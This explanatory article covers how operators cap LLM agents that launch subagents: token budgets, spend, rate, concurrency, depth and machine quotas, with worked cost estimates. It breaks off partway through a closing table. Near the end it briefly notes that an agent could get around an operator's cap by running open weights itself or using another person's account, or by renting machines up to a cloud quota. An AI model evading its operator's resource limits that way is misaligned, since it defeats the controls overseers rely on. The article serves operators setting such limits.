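# Token budgets and subagent limits for language model agents that spawn copies of themselves

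## How a language model agent multiplies itself and what each copy uses

A language model agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model and carries out the actions specified in its output, such as reading a file, running a command or searching the web. One of those actions can be launching another agent. The new agent makes its own model calls and may launch further agents, so a single request can lead to hundreds of running agents. The operator, meaning the person or company running the agent, can limit this growth with token budgets and subagent limits. A token budget caps how much text the models may process before the work stops, and a subagent limit caps how many agents may run at once or over the whole job.

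### The loop inside one agent

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are often short words or pieces of longer ones. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Software converts the prompt into a sequence of integers, each an index into the model's vocabulary. The model uses these to produce more integers, one after another, and software converts the new ones back into text. Each exchange of a prompt for a reply is a model call. Running a trained model to produce output is called inference, and providers meter it in tokens.

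A call to a language model returns only text. The model becomes an agent through the ordinary software around it, called the harness, which sends it a prompt and descriptions of the available tools. If the reply contains a tool call, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the end of the prompt and calls the model again. The loop ends when a reply contains no tool call. *How the agent loop works*, documentation from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, follows a request to fix the failing tests in one file. The first reply leads to a test run with three failures, the second to a look at the source file and its tests, and the third to an edit and a test run that passes. The fourth reply is a sentence of text, so the loop ends.

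Anthropic counts that as four turns, because it defines a turn as one round trip through the loop. Bolin uses "turn" to mean everything between a user's message and the final answer, which may include hundreds of tool calls. A limit of thirty turns could therefore allow far more work under Bolin's definition than under Anthropic's.

The model retains nothing between calls, so the harness sends the full context each time: the standing instructions, the tool descriptions, and every earlier message and tool result (Anthropic, *How Claude Code uses prompt caching*). If the first prompt is 10,000 tokens long and each turn adds 2,000, the first four calls send 10,000, 12,000, 14,000 and 16,000 tokens, or 52,000 in total. Bolin acknowledges that the total data sent grows roughly with the square of the conversation's length.

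Caching makes rereading a prompt much cheaper. The provider reuses its computation for the part of the prompt that has not changed since a recent call, and Anthropic bills that part at roughly 10% of the standard input rate. The match has to be exact from the first token onward, so if something near the top of the prompt changes, everything after it is billed at the full rate. A run that uses many tokens can therefore cost relatively little, so anyone who sets a token budget has to decide whether cached tokens count in full.

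Each model also has a context window, the largest number of tokens, input and output together, that one call can handle. The window doesn't cap the total tokens an agent can use, because when a conversation comes near it, the harness replaces the older history with a summary and the loop continues. Anthropic's kit for building agents sets no maximum on turns or spending unless the developer adds one, and Anthropic warns that the loop can run long on an open-ended prompt, such as a request to improve a codebase.

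### How one agent launches another

An orchestrator is an agent that splits a task and launches other agents to work on the parts. A subagent is an agent launched by another agent, with its own context and model calls. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the launch is an ordinary tool call, and Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* describes what happens after the launch.

To start a subagent, the orchestrator calls a tool named Agent with a message describing the task. The harness opens a new context containing a system prompt (the standing instructions for that type of subagent), the task message, and usually the project's written rules and a snapshot of the code repository. It does not include any of the orchestrator's conversation. The harness then runs the ordinary loop on this new context, with its own tool calls and growing prompts, until the subagent produces its final reply.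 The orchestrator receives only that reply, as the result of the tool call.

The orchestrator's context grows only by the length of the subagent's summary, even if the subagent read a hundred times as much to write it. This is why users like subagents, but it also makes their token use easy to miss. In the developer kit, the usage figure most people would look at first covers only the main loop, and Anthropic directs developers to a separate field for usage across the whole tree of agents.

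A fork is a subagent that inherits the entire conversation so far instead of starting blank. Its prompt begins exactly as its parent's does, so its first call can read the parent's cache. A fork therefore costs less than a fresh subagent that would need the same background.

A Claude Code subagent runs by default on the same model as its parent. With a hosted model, the weights (the very large set of numbers that training produces) stay on the provider's machines, and the new agent consists of a new transcript and a new stream of calls. "Copy" is therefore a slightly misleading word, since the weights aren't duplicated. Launching a subagent takes one tool call and doesn't require renting a server or installing software. Subagents can also launch their own subagents, by default to three layers below the main conversation.

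To launch a copy, the model outputs a request, which the harness can carry out or refuse. The harness is also separate from the model in practice. Codex, for example, runs on the user's computer and sends its calls to an address the user can configure, and InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes it as agnostic about which language model it calls.

### Launching turn by turn and launching by script

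Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that chooses its subagents as it works. It analyses the query, launches three to five subagents in parallel, reads their results, and then either launches more or finishes. Early versions launched 50 subagents for simple queries. Anthropic's engineers fixed this mainly by rewriting the prompts, which guide the lead agent but don't cap the number of subagents. The design itself still slows spawning, because each further batch needs another call to the lead agent's model and every result takes up room in its context.

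Claude Code's dynamic workflows remove most of that restraint. The model writes a JavaScript program for the task, and a separate runtime executes it in the background. In Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*, a sample script of a few lines has one subagent list the source files in a folder, then launches another subagent for each file to look for missing authentication checks. A folder of 400 files therefore produces 400 of these auditors, with no model call in between to consider whether that number is sensible. The script keeps intermediate results in its variables, so only the final answer enters the orchestrator's context.

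Anthropic says a run uses dozens to hundreds of agents, compared with a few delegated tasks per turn for ordinary subagents. The runtime stops a run at 1,000 agents to guard against runaway loops. Some scripts run for a number of rounds that can't be known in advance. For example, one suggested use is a search for unreliable tests that repeats until two rounds in a row find nothing new.

Anthropic's main example in *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* is Jarred Sumner's port of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. One workflow used hundreds of agents in parallel to write the Rust files, with two reviewers on each file. The port came to roughly 750,000 lines and took eleven days from first commit to merge. Anthropic warns that workflows can use substantially more tokens than a typical session, but gives no token count for the port.

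In an interactive session, a person normally sees the planned phases and approves the run before it starts. In unattended use, Claude Code does not ask for approval, and permission settings chosen in advance determine whether the run proceeds. With the ultracode setting on, the model plans a workflow for every substantive task without being asked, and Anthropic notes that a single prompt can lead to several workflows in a row.

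Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel* describes two more arrangements: independent sessions that a person starts and checks on later, and teams in which a lead session supervises others. Workflow agents and team members have their own limits, so a cap on ordinary subagents does not apply to them.

### What one more agent uses

Each copy mainly uses tokens. A new subagent processes its own system prompt, tool descriptions and task message, then everything it reads, which the harness resends every turn. Its first call can't use the orchestrator's cache because the two prompts begin differently. It builds its own cache, which by default expires after five minutes without use. When a workflow starts several matching agents at once, Claude Code delays all but the first for up to five seconds so that the rest can reuse the start of the prompt, which the first one has cached.

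In June 2025 Anthropic reported that its agents typically used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems about fifteen times as many. By those figures, a multi-agent system uses nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent. The figures come from one company's data on models it has since replaced, so they are a rough guide at best.

Each call also uses up part of the account's rate limit, the maximum number of requests or tokens a provider allows per minute. A subagent's requests count toward the same usage limits as the main conversation, so twenty agents working at once will reach a shared limit much sooner than one would.

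Subagents also use resources on the machine that runs the harness. Claude Code writes each subagent's transcript to disk and keeps it for 30 days by default. A subagent can also get a separate working copy of the repository, so that parallel edits do not collide. The commands a subagent runs, such as a test suite or a compiler, take as much processor time and memory as when a person runs them. Claude Code runs fewer workflow agents at once on a machine with fewer processors. Anthropic gives the reason as "Bounds local resource use" but provides no measurement. The load presumably depends much more on what the agents run than on how many there are.

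### Inference and infrastructure

Each copy uses inference and infrastructure. Inference is the running of the model. It is measured in tokens, and somebody either pays for it or supplies the processor time. Infrastructure is the machines, processors, memory and storage that an agent uses or rents. Who meters each depends on where the model runs.

| | A provider hosts the model | The operator runs the weights |
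| :- | :- | :- |
| Inference | The provider counts tokens on every call, bills for them and enforces rate limits. The harness can keep a count of its own. | The operator's serving software can count tokens, but no outside party does. The cost shows up as processor time. |
| Infrastructure | The operator's computer or cloud account meters the harness and its tools. | The operator's computer or cloud account meters the harness, its tools and the model itself. |

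When a model is hosted, its provider also counts the tokens used and can refuse a call whatever happens on the operator's side. An operator who runs the model themselves has to build equivalent controls and keep them out of the agent's reach. Running the model also blurs the distinction between token and infrastructure limits, because the processors that serve the model are part of the infrastructure, and limiting them indirectly limits tokens.

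### The kinds of limit

An operator can choose from the following, and most real set-ups combine several.

- A token budget stops a run, an agent or a group of agents after a set number of tokens.
- A spend cap makes further model calls fail once their cost reaches a set sum.
- A rate limit restricts requests or tokens per minute, which slows use without bounding the total.
- A fan-out limit restricts how many subagents one agent may launch.
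- A depth limit restricts how many layers of subagents may lie below the first agent, which is at depth 0.
- A concurrency cap restricts how many agents may run at the same moment.
- A total spawn cap restricts how many agents may start over a whole run.
- An infrastructure quota restricts the machines, processors, memory or storage that an agent may use or rent.
- Budget conservation is a rule for sharing: an agent's own use plus everything it grants its subagents may not exceed what it received.

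Where the model runs affects which of these limits, alone or together, bound how much effort an agent can add for itself. If an agent on a laptop launches 300 subagents to read and summarise documents, the provider's hardware does nearly all the computation and the laptop mostly sends and receives text, so a quota on machines would barely restrict it. If the same model's weights run on rented machines, the quota may become the most important limit, and the provider's spend cap no longer applies.

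## Estimating how many agents and tokens a run can reach

Before setting a limit, an operator needs a rough idea of how large a run could grow without one. The estimate depends on how many subagents each agent launches, how many layers deep the launching goes, how many turns each agent takes and how much text each turn adds. The example below uses round, plausible numbers that were not measured, so operators should substitute figures from their own runs.

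### The number of agents

Suppose every agent launches b subagents and the launching stops at depth d. There is one agent at depth 0, then b agents at depth 1, b² at depth 2, and so on, so the total is:

1 + b + b² + … + b^d

If each agent spawns five subagents (b = 5) and spawning goes three layers deep (d = 3), the run reaches 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 agents. Depth matters so much because the last layer holds 125 of them. A fourth layer would bring the total to 781, and stopping at two would leave 31. Fan-out matters too, since six subagents each instead of five would raise the three-layer total to 259.

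Fan-out here means the total number of subagents an agent launches over its lifetime. An orchestrator that launches five subagents, reads their results and launches five more has a fan-out of 10. If every agent above the last layer did the same, a tree with three layers of subagents would reach 1,111 agents, including the orchestrator.

The formula gives the maximum for a given b and d. Most real trees are probably smaller, because many subagents do their work without launching others. Scripted workflows tend to be wide and shallow. The 400-file audit, for instance, takes 402 agents in two layers, counting the orchestrator and the subagent that lists the files. To estimate the size of a run like that, the operator mainly needs to know how many items are on the list.

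### The tokens each agent reads

The harness resends the whole context on every turn, so an agent's input depends on its starting context (s tokens), the tokens each turn adds (a) and the number of turns (T). The first turn reads s tokens, the second s + a, and the last s + (T − 1)a. Added up, they come to:

sT + aT(T − 1)/2

An agent that starts with 10,000 tokens, adds 2,000 per turn and runs for 50 turns reads 2.95 million tokens in total. The starting tokens, which it reads every turn, account for 500,000 of these, and the added tokens account for the other 2.45 million. A full tree of 156 such agents reads about 460 million tokens. Nearly all of that is rereading, because each agent's last prompt is only 108,000 tokens long.

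The number of turns has the largest effect because token use grows roughly with its square. An agent that runs for 100 turns reads 10.9 million tokens, 3.7 times as many as one that runs for 50. Two 50-turn agents read 5.9 million between them, so splitting a long job can save tokens if the subagents divide the work without repeating it. The higher token use of Anthropic's multi-agent systems suggests that in practice the extra agents mostly do additional work rather than share the same work.

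The number of tokens added per turn depends on what the agent reads. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists rough sizes of about 2,500 tokens for an average web page, 25,000 for a large documentation page and 125,000 for a research paper in PDF form. An estimate of 2,000 tokens a turn is plausible for an agent that reads excerpts of code, but far too low for one that reads papers.

Text that enters the context earlier also adds more to the total, because more calls reread it. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) derives an exact rule: if one stretch of a run adds g tokens to the context and n calls follow it, those calls read n × g more tokens. If the example agent opens an extra 20,000-token log file on turn 10, it rereads that file on each of the 40 remaining turns, which adds 800,000 tokens, or 27% of its original total.

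The formula stops working once the harness replaces the history with a summary, though 108,000 tokens is well short of the million that most current Claude models allow. Anthropic also changed its tokenizer (the software that cuts text into tokens) with the Claude 4.7 models, and the new one produces about 30% more tokens from the same text. An estimate for a newer model based on an older model's logs therefore needs to be raised by about 30%.

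### What the example costs

Anthropic lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens, so 460 million tokens would cost about $1,840 without caching. With caching, writing new text to the cache costs $5 per million tokens, and reading it back on later turns costs $0.20 per million. Each agent writes 108,000 tokens to the cache and reads the other 2.84 million from it.

Output costs $20 per million tokens. Assume that the model itself writes 500 of the 2,000 tokens each turn adds, and that the rest are tool results. The bill is then:

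| | Tokens per agent | Price per million | Cost per agent | Cost for 156 agents |
| :- | -: | -: | -: | -: |
| Cache writes | 108,000 | $5.00 | $0.54 | $84 |
| Cache reads | 2,842,000 | $0.20 | $0.57 | $89 |
| Output | 25,000 | $20.00 | $0.50 | $78 |
| Total | 2,975,000 | | $1.61 | $251 |

Without caching, the same run would cost about $1,920 including output, so caching cuts the bill by 87%. With caching, output is less than 1% of the tokens but 31% of the cost. An operator who watches only the token count would hardly notice if the agents began writing twice as much, which would raise the bill by nearly a third.

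Caching doesn't change how rereading grows. exe.dev's *expensively quadratic* shows this in a diagram where the cache reads of successive calls form a widening triangle. In the example, going from 50 turns to 100 roughly doubles the cost of cache writes and output but multiplies the cost of cache reads by 3.8. In long sessions, cache reads can become the main expense. Alderson's *Watch out for cache read costs* puts them at $16.31 for a 100-turn run on Claude Opus 5 with an average context of roughly 330,000 tokens. Multiplying the turns by the average context gives 33 million tokens, which at that model's $0.50 per million cost $16.50, nearly the same figure.

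The table assumes that no cache expires, which is a little optimistic. If an orchestrator waits 25 minutes for its subagents, its five-minute cache expires and it must write its whole context to the cache again. For a full-length context, that costs $0.54, compared with $0.02 for a cache read. If all 31 agents that launch others each lost a full-length cache once, the run would cost about $16 more.

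### Why a concurrency cap doesn't bound the total

Under a concurrency cap, each agent that finishes frees a slot for another. The number that can run in a given period is:

slots × length of the period ÷ time per agent

With 20 slots and 25 minutes per agent, 1,152 agents can run in a day. If each is like the example agent, they read 3.4 billion tokens and cost about $1,850. The tree of 156 agents would take at least three and a quarter hours to run in 20 slots and would use the same number of tokens as if all the agents ran at once. With Claude Code's default of 16 workflow agents at a time, a run could reach Claude Code's separate cap of 1,000 agents in about 26 hours.

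A concurrency cap bounds the total number of agents if the operator also limits how long the run may last, but that number can be a misleading guide to token use. If the agents stopped after five minutes and 10 turns, 5,760 of them could run in a day. Each would read only 190,000 tokens, so together they would read about 1.1 billion, a third as many as before, even though there would be five times as many agents.

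### How many agents a rate limit can sustain

The example agent takes 50 turns in 25 minutes, or two a minute. It reads an average of 59,000 tokens a turn, or 118,000 a minute. Dividing the rate limit by that figure gives the number of agents that can run at full speed. A limit of 2 million tokens a minute supports about 17 agents. Launching more doesn't increase the number of tokens processed per minute, because the extra calls wait or fail.

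The average is misleading when agents start together, because they all reach their highest usage at the same time. Each agent reads 22,000 tokens in its first minute but 214,000 in its last, and at that rate the limit supports only nine agents. A batch of 17 would stay under the limit for the first half of its work and then start hitting it.

A limit of 2 million tokens a minute allows 2.88 billion a day, enough for six runs of the 156-agent tree. A rate limit therefore caps the tokens used in a day or a month, but a single run can use any number of tokens if it lasts long enough. The estimate also depends heavily on how the provider counts tokens. If cache reads didn't count towards the limit, each example agent would use only about 4,300 tokens a minute, and the same limit would sustain more than 460 agents.

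### How well estimates match real runs

The formulas are exact, so any error in an estimate comes from the inputs. The operator can look up the price and measure the starting context, but the number of turns depends on what the agent finds and decides.

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, each with its code repository and tests. Eight models (Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-Coder) attempted each issue four times, for a total of 16,000 runs. All ran in the OpenHands harness, which carries the full history forward on every turn, as the context-growth formula assumes. The study measured token use per agent and didn't test how large a tree of subagents becomes.

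Input was the main cost in the Sonnet 4.5 runs. Bai and colleagues found that cache reads were the largest category of both tokens and dollars in every phase, from setup to final checks. At Sonnet 4.5's list prices, cache reads would likewise make up 52% of the example agent's cost. The input share varies between systems, though. In ChatDev, where agents playing programmer and reviewer pass work back and forth, it was only 53.9% over 30 runs, according to RDEL's *Where do all the tokens go in agentic software engineering?*.

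The study also found that a coding task used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-turn chat about code. Anthropic reported that its own agents used about four times as many tokens as a chat. The gap is probably due mostly to what each source counted and which chats it used for comparison. Because the ratio varies this much, it is of little use for setting a limit.

Token use varied widely between tasks and between attempts at the same task. The issue that took the most tokens needed about 7 million more on average than the issue that took the fewest. When one model tried one issue four times, the attempt that used the most tokens typically used about twice as many as the attempt that used the fewest, and in the most extreme case 30 times as many. Token use also varied most from run to run on the issues that took the most tokens.

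Accuracy rose modestly from the attempt that used the fewest tokens to the next lowest, then levelled off. In the attempts that used many tokens, the agents opened and edited the same files again and again, which suggests that many of them were repeating work without making progress. The researchers observed this correlation in ordinary runs and didn't cut any short to test the effect. Still, it makes it less likely that capping the runs that use the most tokens would lose much finished work.

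The time a task would take a person is a weak guide to how many tokens an agent will use on it. Professional developers had estimated how long each issue would take a person, and those estimates had a rank correlation of only 0.32 with the tokens used (1 would be perfect agreement). Of the issues rated at under 15 minutes, 6.7% took more tokens than the average issue rated at over an hour.

The choice of model has a more consistent effect on token use. Kimi-K2 and Sonnet 4.5 each used over 1.5 million more tokens per issue than GPT-5 on average, and the models ranked in roughly the same order on the 230 issues that all of them solved and the 100 that none did. GPT-5 used less than half a million more tokens on the issues that none solved than on those that all solved, while Kimi-K2 used about 2 million more. An operator who changes models should therefore make a new estimate.

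### Asking the agent for an estimate

An agent can inspect the files and tools it is about to use, which may help it predict how many tokens it will consume. Bai and colleagues tested such predictions by telling each model to explore the repository, optionally run commands, and then estimate how many tokens it would take to fix an issue, without attempting the fix. Each model made three predictions per issue.

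The highest correlation between predicted and actual token use was 0.39, for Sonnet 4.5's output tokens. For input tokens, which make up nearly all of the total, the highest was 0.38. Every model's predictions were too low, especially for input tokens. A worked example in the prompt could have lowered the predictions, so the researchers removed it for two models that still followed the instructions without it. Those models' predictions then fell even further short of actual use.

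For Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, predicting a task's token cost also cost over twice as much as the task itself, while for GPT-5.2 it cost less than 6% as much. In *How are AI agents spending your tokens?* (Smith, 2026), Jiaxin Pei, one of the researchers, says, "Agents are not capable of predicting their own token costs." The paper is less blunt and describes the predictions as good enough to identify some expensive tasks in advance, which seems fair for correlations of this size.

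Newer models still make unreliable estimates. Ouyang and colleagues collected 11,712 runs from six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 240 tasks. They asked agents for a range that should contain the true total 90% of the time, but the ranges agents gave before the run started contained it only 52.7% of the time. TokenCast, their forecasting program, learns from recorded runs and makes no model calls. Its ranges contained the total 82.0% of the time, partly because they were more than twice as wide.

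Forecasts became much more accurate once a run was under way. For GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Verified, TokenCast's average error fell from 144,000 tokens at the start to 80,000 when it could update after each call. Before the run, TokenCast was on average slightly less accurate than the best competing method, so there may not be much information to forecast from at that point.

Token use is more predictable for some tasks. On LongBench-v2, a set of questions about long documents, TokenCast's forecasts for GPT-5.4 made before the run began had an error of only 4.2% of average use. This is presumably because the document supplies most of the tokens and its length is known in advance.

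### The margin this implies

For one agent repeating a familiar task, a reasonable token allowance is twice the average use in earlier runs. This covers the ordinary spread that Bai and colleagues found between attempts, but not the 30-fold case, which an operator would usually want to stop anyway. For a mixture of tasks, the allowance should be based on the tasks that use the most tokens, not on the average.

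Total token use is easier to predict for a large tree than for a single agent, because high and low runs partly cancel. Suppose each agent's use has a standard deviation equal to its average. If the agents vary independently, the total for 156 of them would typically be off by only about 8%. One agent that used 30 times its share would raise the total by only 19%. Subagents working on the same difficult codebase won't be fully independent, so the real spread is likely to be wider.

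Mistakes that affect every agent don't cancel out. If each agent launches six subagents instead of five and takes 70 turns instead of 50, the total in the example roughly triples, from 460 million tokens to 1.43 billion. When the fan-out and the number of turns are guesses, a threefold margin is therefore about the smallest that makes sense, and a model's own prediction is best treated as a minimum.

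A trial run is the cheapest way to narrow that margin. Anthropic recommends trying a workflow on a small slice first, such as one directory instead of the whole repository, and its progress view shows the tokens each agent uses. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that a cheap probe could predict the cost of a new coding task. The trial should resemble the real work. When Ouyang and colleagues applied TokenCast to an unfamiliar kind of task, its mid-run forecasts had 47% more error than the agents' own predictions. After TokenCast had learned from 20 tasks of the new kind, its forecasts had 15% less error than the agents' predictions. Even a slice of the right kind of work will give too low a figure if it happens to be easy, and it won't show how much the harder tasks vary.

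## Deciding whether to limit inference or infrastructure

An operator can limit the tokens a run uses or the machines it runs on. The better choice depends on which resource runs out first as agents multiply and which one makes up most of the cost. Both of these factors depend on where the model runs and what the agents do.

### Finding the resource that runs out first

The number of agents a resource can support is the amount available divided by the amount one agent uses. The resource that supports the fewest agents runs out first. The calculation should use an agent's average for tokens, money and processor time, but its peak for memory, because a machine that runs out of memory usually kills a process instead of slowing it down.

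*AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much processor time and memory coding agents use. It recorded 144 runs of Claude Code on software engineering tasks, each in its own container (an isolated share of a machine), on a computer with 24 processor cores and 128 GB of memory. An agent used 8% or 13% of one core on average, depending on the model. Its memory use started at about 185 MB, but tools such as test suites could push it to 2–4 GB for a second or two.

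Suppose the example agent runs on that computer under a rate limit of 2 million tokens a minute, and the operator will spend up to $100 an hour on tokens:

| Resource | Available | One agent uses | Agents supported |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| Rate limit | 2,000,000 tokens a minute | 118,000 tokens a minute | 17 |
| Token spending | $100 an hour | $3.86 an hour | 25 |
| Memory | 128 GB | up to 4 GB | 32 |
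| Processor time | 24 cores | 0.13 cores | 184 |

The agents reach the rate limit first, at 17 agents. They would reach the spending limit first if the provider didn't count cache reads towards the rate limit. Which limit comes first can easily change, so it's worth redoing the division whenever the model, the provider's terms or the type of work changes.

An agent that can rent machines on the operator's cloud account can use as many as the account's quota permits, not just those running today.

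### When a provider hosts the model

The example agent uses $3.86 worth of Claude Opus 5.5 tokens an hour. *Amazon ECS Pricing* lists a cloud container with one virtual processor and 2 GB of memory at about 5 cents an hour, or about 4 cents on an Arm processor. The tokens therefore cost roughly 80 to 100 times as much as the container.

One of these containers has enough processor time for about seven agents at the averages Zheng and colleagues measured, and enough memory if the agents' tools use little of it. Those seven agents would use $27 of tokens an hour. To hold token spending to $100 an hour with a machine quota alone, the operator could allow only about four containers, and a single test suite that needed 4 GB would then fail. Any quota large enough for ordinary tools would do little to limit token use.

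The gap is narrower for an agent that makes few calls or uses a cheap model. In an example from Anthropic, an hour-long session on the company's servers costs $0.50 in tokens and $0.08 in machine time, a ratio of about six. That session reads 50,000 tokens in total, fewer than the example agent reads in an average turn. On Claude Haiku 5.5, the example agent's tokens would cost about $0.19 an hour, only four times as much as the container.

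Local hardware still has some effect, because Claude Code runs up to 16 workflow agents at once by default, but fewer when fewer processors are available. Anthropic says this also happens inside a container with a processor limit, so a processor quota can slow a workflow even when the model runs elsewhere. The quota doesn't reduce the total number of agents a run may launch, and the operator can set the limit on simultaneous agents to any number up to 256.

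### When the operator runs the model

If the operator runs open weights, every token comes from the operator's own accelerators (GPUs or similar chips). A quota on accelerators is then also a limit on inference, because agents beyond what the chips can serve have to wait. The number they can sustain is:

accelerators × tokens per second per accelerator ÷ tokens per second per agent

The example agent generates 25,000 tokens in 25 minutes, or about 17 a second. If an accelerator can generate 2,000 tokens a second across all requests, it could produce the output of 120 agents, but it also has to process their prompts. With caching, each agent adds about 72 new prompt tokens a second, so an accelerator that can process 10,000 a second could handle the prompts of 139 agents if it did nothing else. Because the same chip does both jobs, it can sustain about 64 agents. Without caching, it would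 have to process nearly 2,000 prompt tokens a second for each agent and could sustain only about five.

These speeds are round numbers chosen for the example, and a published benchmark may not be a good substitute. *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* (Raj, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) measures throughput as input and output tokens together, so its figures can't go into a formula for output alone. In its tests, throughput rose as the GPU handled more requests at once and then began to level off, particularly with long inputs and outputs. The paper attributes the leveling off to each request's cached context, which takes up the GPU's memory capacity and bandwidth.

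Long-running agents may fill an accelerator's memory before they reach the limit set by its speed. If the cache takes 100 KB per token, the example agent's average context of 59,000 tokens occupies 5.9 GB. An accelerator with 40 GB left after loading the weights could hold the contexts of six agents, although its speed would allow 64. The serving software could move idle contexts elsewhere, but it would then have to load them back or read the prompts again.

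An accelerator quota works like a rate limit. At 2,000 tokens a second, one accelerator can generate 7.2 million tokens an hour however many agents share it, but the total is unlimited unless the run also has an end time. The quota limits computation more directly than tokens, because agents can get more tokens from the same chips by switching to a smaller model. A CPU quota does little to limit either, because the model runs mainly on accelerators.

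### When tools do most of the work

Training runs, simulations and large builds can use far more machine time than the agent's own process. *TideSand* (Li, Li et al., 2026) compared inference and infrastructure costs for three OpenAI models on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents. Processors and memory made up 16.4% of the total cost with GPT-6 Sol, 33.5% with GPT-6.1 Sol and 74.2% with GPT-6 Luna. The comparison left out tasks that need GPUs, so the share would probably be higher for work such as training models.

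Token prices can explain most of the difference between Sol and Luna in the machine share of total cost. Luna's list prices are a twentieth of Sol's. If both had used the same tokens and machine time, the lower prices alone would have raised the machine share from Sol's 16.4% to about 80%, slightly more than Luna's 74.2% in the study.

The example agent shows the same effect. A container with eight processors and 16 GB, the size that Li and colleagues gave to agents trying to speed up algorithms, costs about 39 cents an hour at AWS's rates. Machines would then make up these shares of the hourly cost:

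| Model | 1 processor, 2 GB | 8 processors, 16 GB |
| :- | -: | -: |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1% | 9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 21% | 68% |

A token cap does little to reduce the bill in the bottom right corner. At GPT-6 Luna's 74.2% infrastructure share, halving the tokens without shortening the machine time would save only 13%. A cap that ends an agent early may save more, because a typical sandbox (the isolated environment where an agent's tools run) reserves processors and memory for the agent's whole task, including time spent waiting for the model. That saving requires the harness to shut the sandbox down promptly.

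Tools can also take up most of the running time. Raj and colleagues timed an agent that searched a 115 GB document collection, and the search took 81–83% of the time on a system with a slower GPU and up to 89% on one with a faster GPU. But for an agent that solved maths problems with an outside calculator service, running the model took 88% of the time with the slower GPU and 77% with the faster one. When inference gets faster, tools take a larger share of the running time, so a processor quota that made little difference before can start to slow the agents down.

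Processor quotas can slow this kind of work sharply. *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency* (2026) cites an experiment in which raising an agent's allocation from two cores to eight cut its latency 13-fold. That result comes from one question-answering workload under one set of conditions, so the effect may not usually be this large.

It is hard to predict how many agents a machine quota will allow, though. When Li and colleagues reserved each sandbox's full allocation in one set of runs, the host averaged only 23% processor use. Their scheduler shared the idle capacity and completed 3.8 to 10 times as many tool calls per hour on the same hardware. An operator who improves the scheduling could therefore allow several times as much agent activity under the same machine quota.

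Running many agents on too few machines can also distort their results. In the algorithm tasks, the agent's score depends on how fast its code runs. When the researchers replayed the same finished solutions on an overcommitted host, the scores changed by 77% on average, compared with 4% under their scheduler. An agent that measures performance on a crowded machine could wrongly conclude that its code is slow and change its plans, a problem that a token cap doesn't cause.

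### The argument for limiting inference

The argument for treating inference as the main limit is that an agent can't do any work without calling the model. Each agent that does so reads its starting context at least once, which takes 10,000 tokens in the example. A budget of 460 million tokens that counts cached tokens in full therefore allows at most 46,000 such agents, wherever they run. This is a loose limit on the number of agents but a firm limit on their total model work. With a hosted model, a machine quota doesn't firmly limit that work.

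This argument is strong for a single operator using a hosted model, because one account pays for every agent and the provider keeps its own count of usage. It also applies to Claude Code's workflow scripts. Anthropic gives the script no direct access to files or the command line, so it has to launch agents to do that work, and they all use tokens.

The argument is weaker for an ordinary script that an agent writes and runs with a command-line tool. A 500-token command costs one cent on Claude Opus 5.5. If it starts a 24-hour simulation on 100 of the eight-processor containers, the machines will cost about $950. The agent doesn't need to call the model again until the simulation ends, so a token cap wouldn't prevent or record that cost. A short script can also delete files or send thousands of requests to a website, and it may use little machine time as well as few tokens.

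Token counts are also a poor guide to the resources that tools will need. Zheng and colleagues found almost no correlation (below 0.11) between the number of conversation rounds in a task and its peak memory. Memory use depended on which commands the agent ran. Test suites could use gigabytes, while checking the state of a repository took only a few megabytes.

Even so, the point where model replies arrive is a useful place to control machine use. Li and colleagues' scheduler sits between the agent and its model. When a reply contains a command that may be heavy, the scheduler holds the reply until the machine has room, and the only effect on the agent is a slower response. The scheduler estimates how much room a command needs from the agent's recent commands, so it can be wrong. If the machine becomes overloaded, it can also stop some commands and restore the sandbox to an earlier state.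 The harness could refuse a large job at the same point, but it would need a rule about machine use as well as a token count.

If only one limit is used, limiting inference is better than limiting infrastructure when the agents mainly read, reason and write. An inference limit restricts how many decisions the agents can make, but not how much computation each decision can start.

### Arguments from AI governance

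AI governance researchers have debated a similar question for regulators. Existing rules mostly decide which models need oversight based on training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that heavy use of inference could make a model below such a threshold as capable as one above it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assesses twenty ways to govern inference directly. One is to set quotas on requests, tokens or compute, which would let a provider change a customer's inference limit without new infrastructure. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and AWS already run such quotas for commercial reasons.

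*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) argues that inference compute is a poor basis for regulation. The link between compute and capability is less well established for inference than for training. It is also unclear what counts as one run, because several parties can run the same agent on one problem, perhaps without knowing about each other, and an agent can reuse results stored from an earlier run. An agent that keeps learning can also train its model to do in one step what used to take many.

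Most of these objections matter less to a single operator, who can see every agent on the account and decide where a run begins and ends. Two still apply. An agent with good notes from yesterday can do more with today's token budget, and one that can train its own model can use more machine time to reduce the tokens it needs. Access to training hardware is therefore another reason to limit machines.

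Results also don't rise in proportion to tokens when budgets are very large. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* notes that a model at GPT-4's level might not be able to make good use of most of a 100,000-fold increase in inference. A token cap therefore limits how much work an agent can do but doesn't measure its capability, so an operator shouldn't assume that halving the tokens halves the risk.

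Ansari also notes that a platform's controls become less effective when people run open weights on their own hardware. An agent that can run open weights itself, or use someone else's account, may get around an operator's cap on a hosted model.

### Choosing the limit

In practice, the choice depends on who runs the model and how much the tools do:

| Deployment | Likely to run out first | Main limit | What it leaves open |
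| :- | :- | :- | :- |
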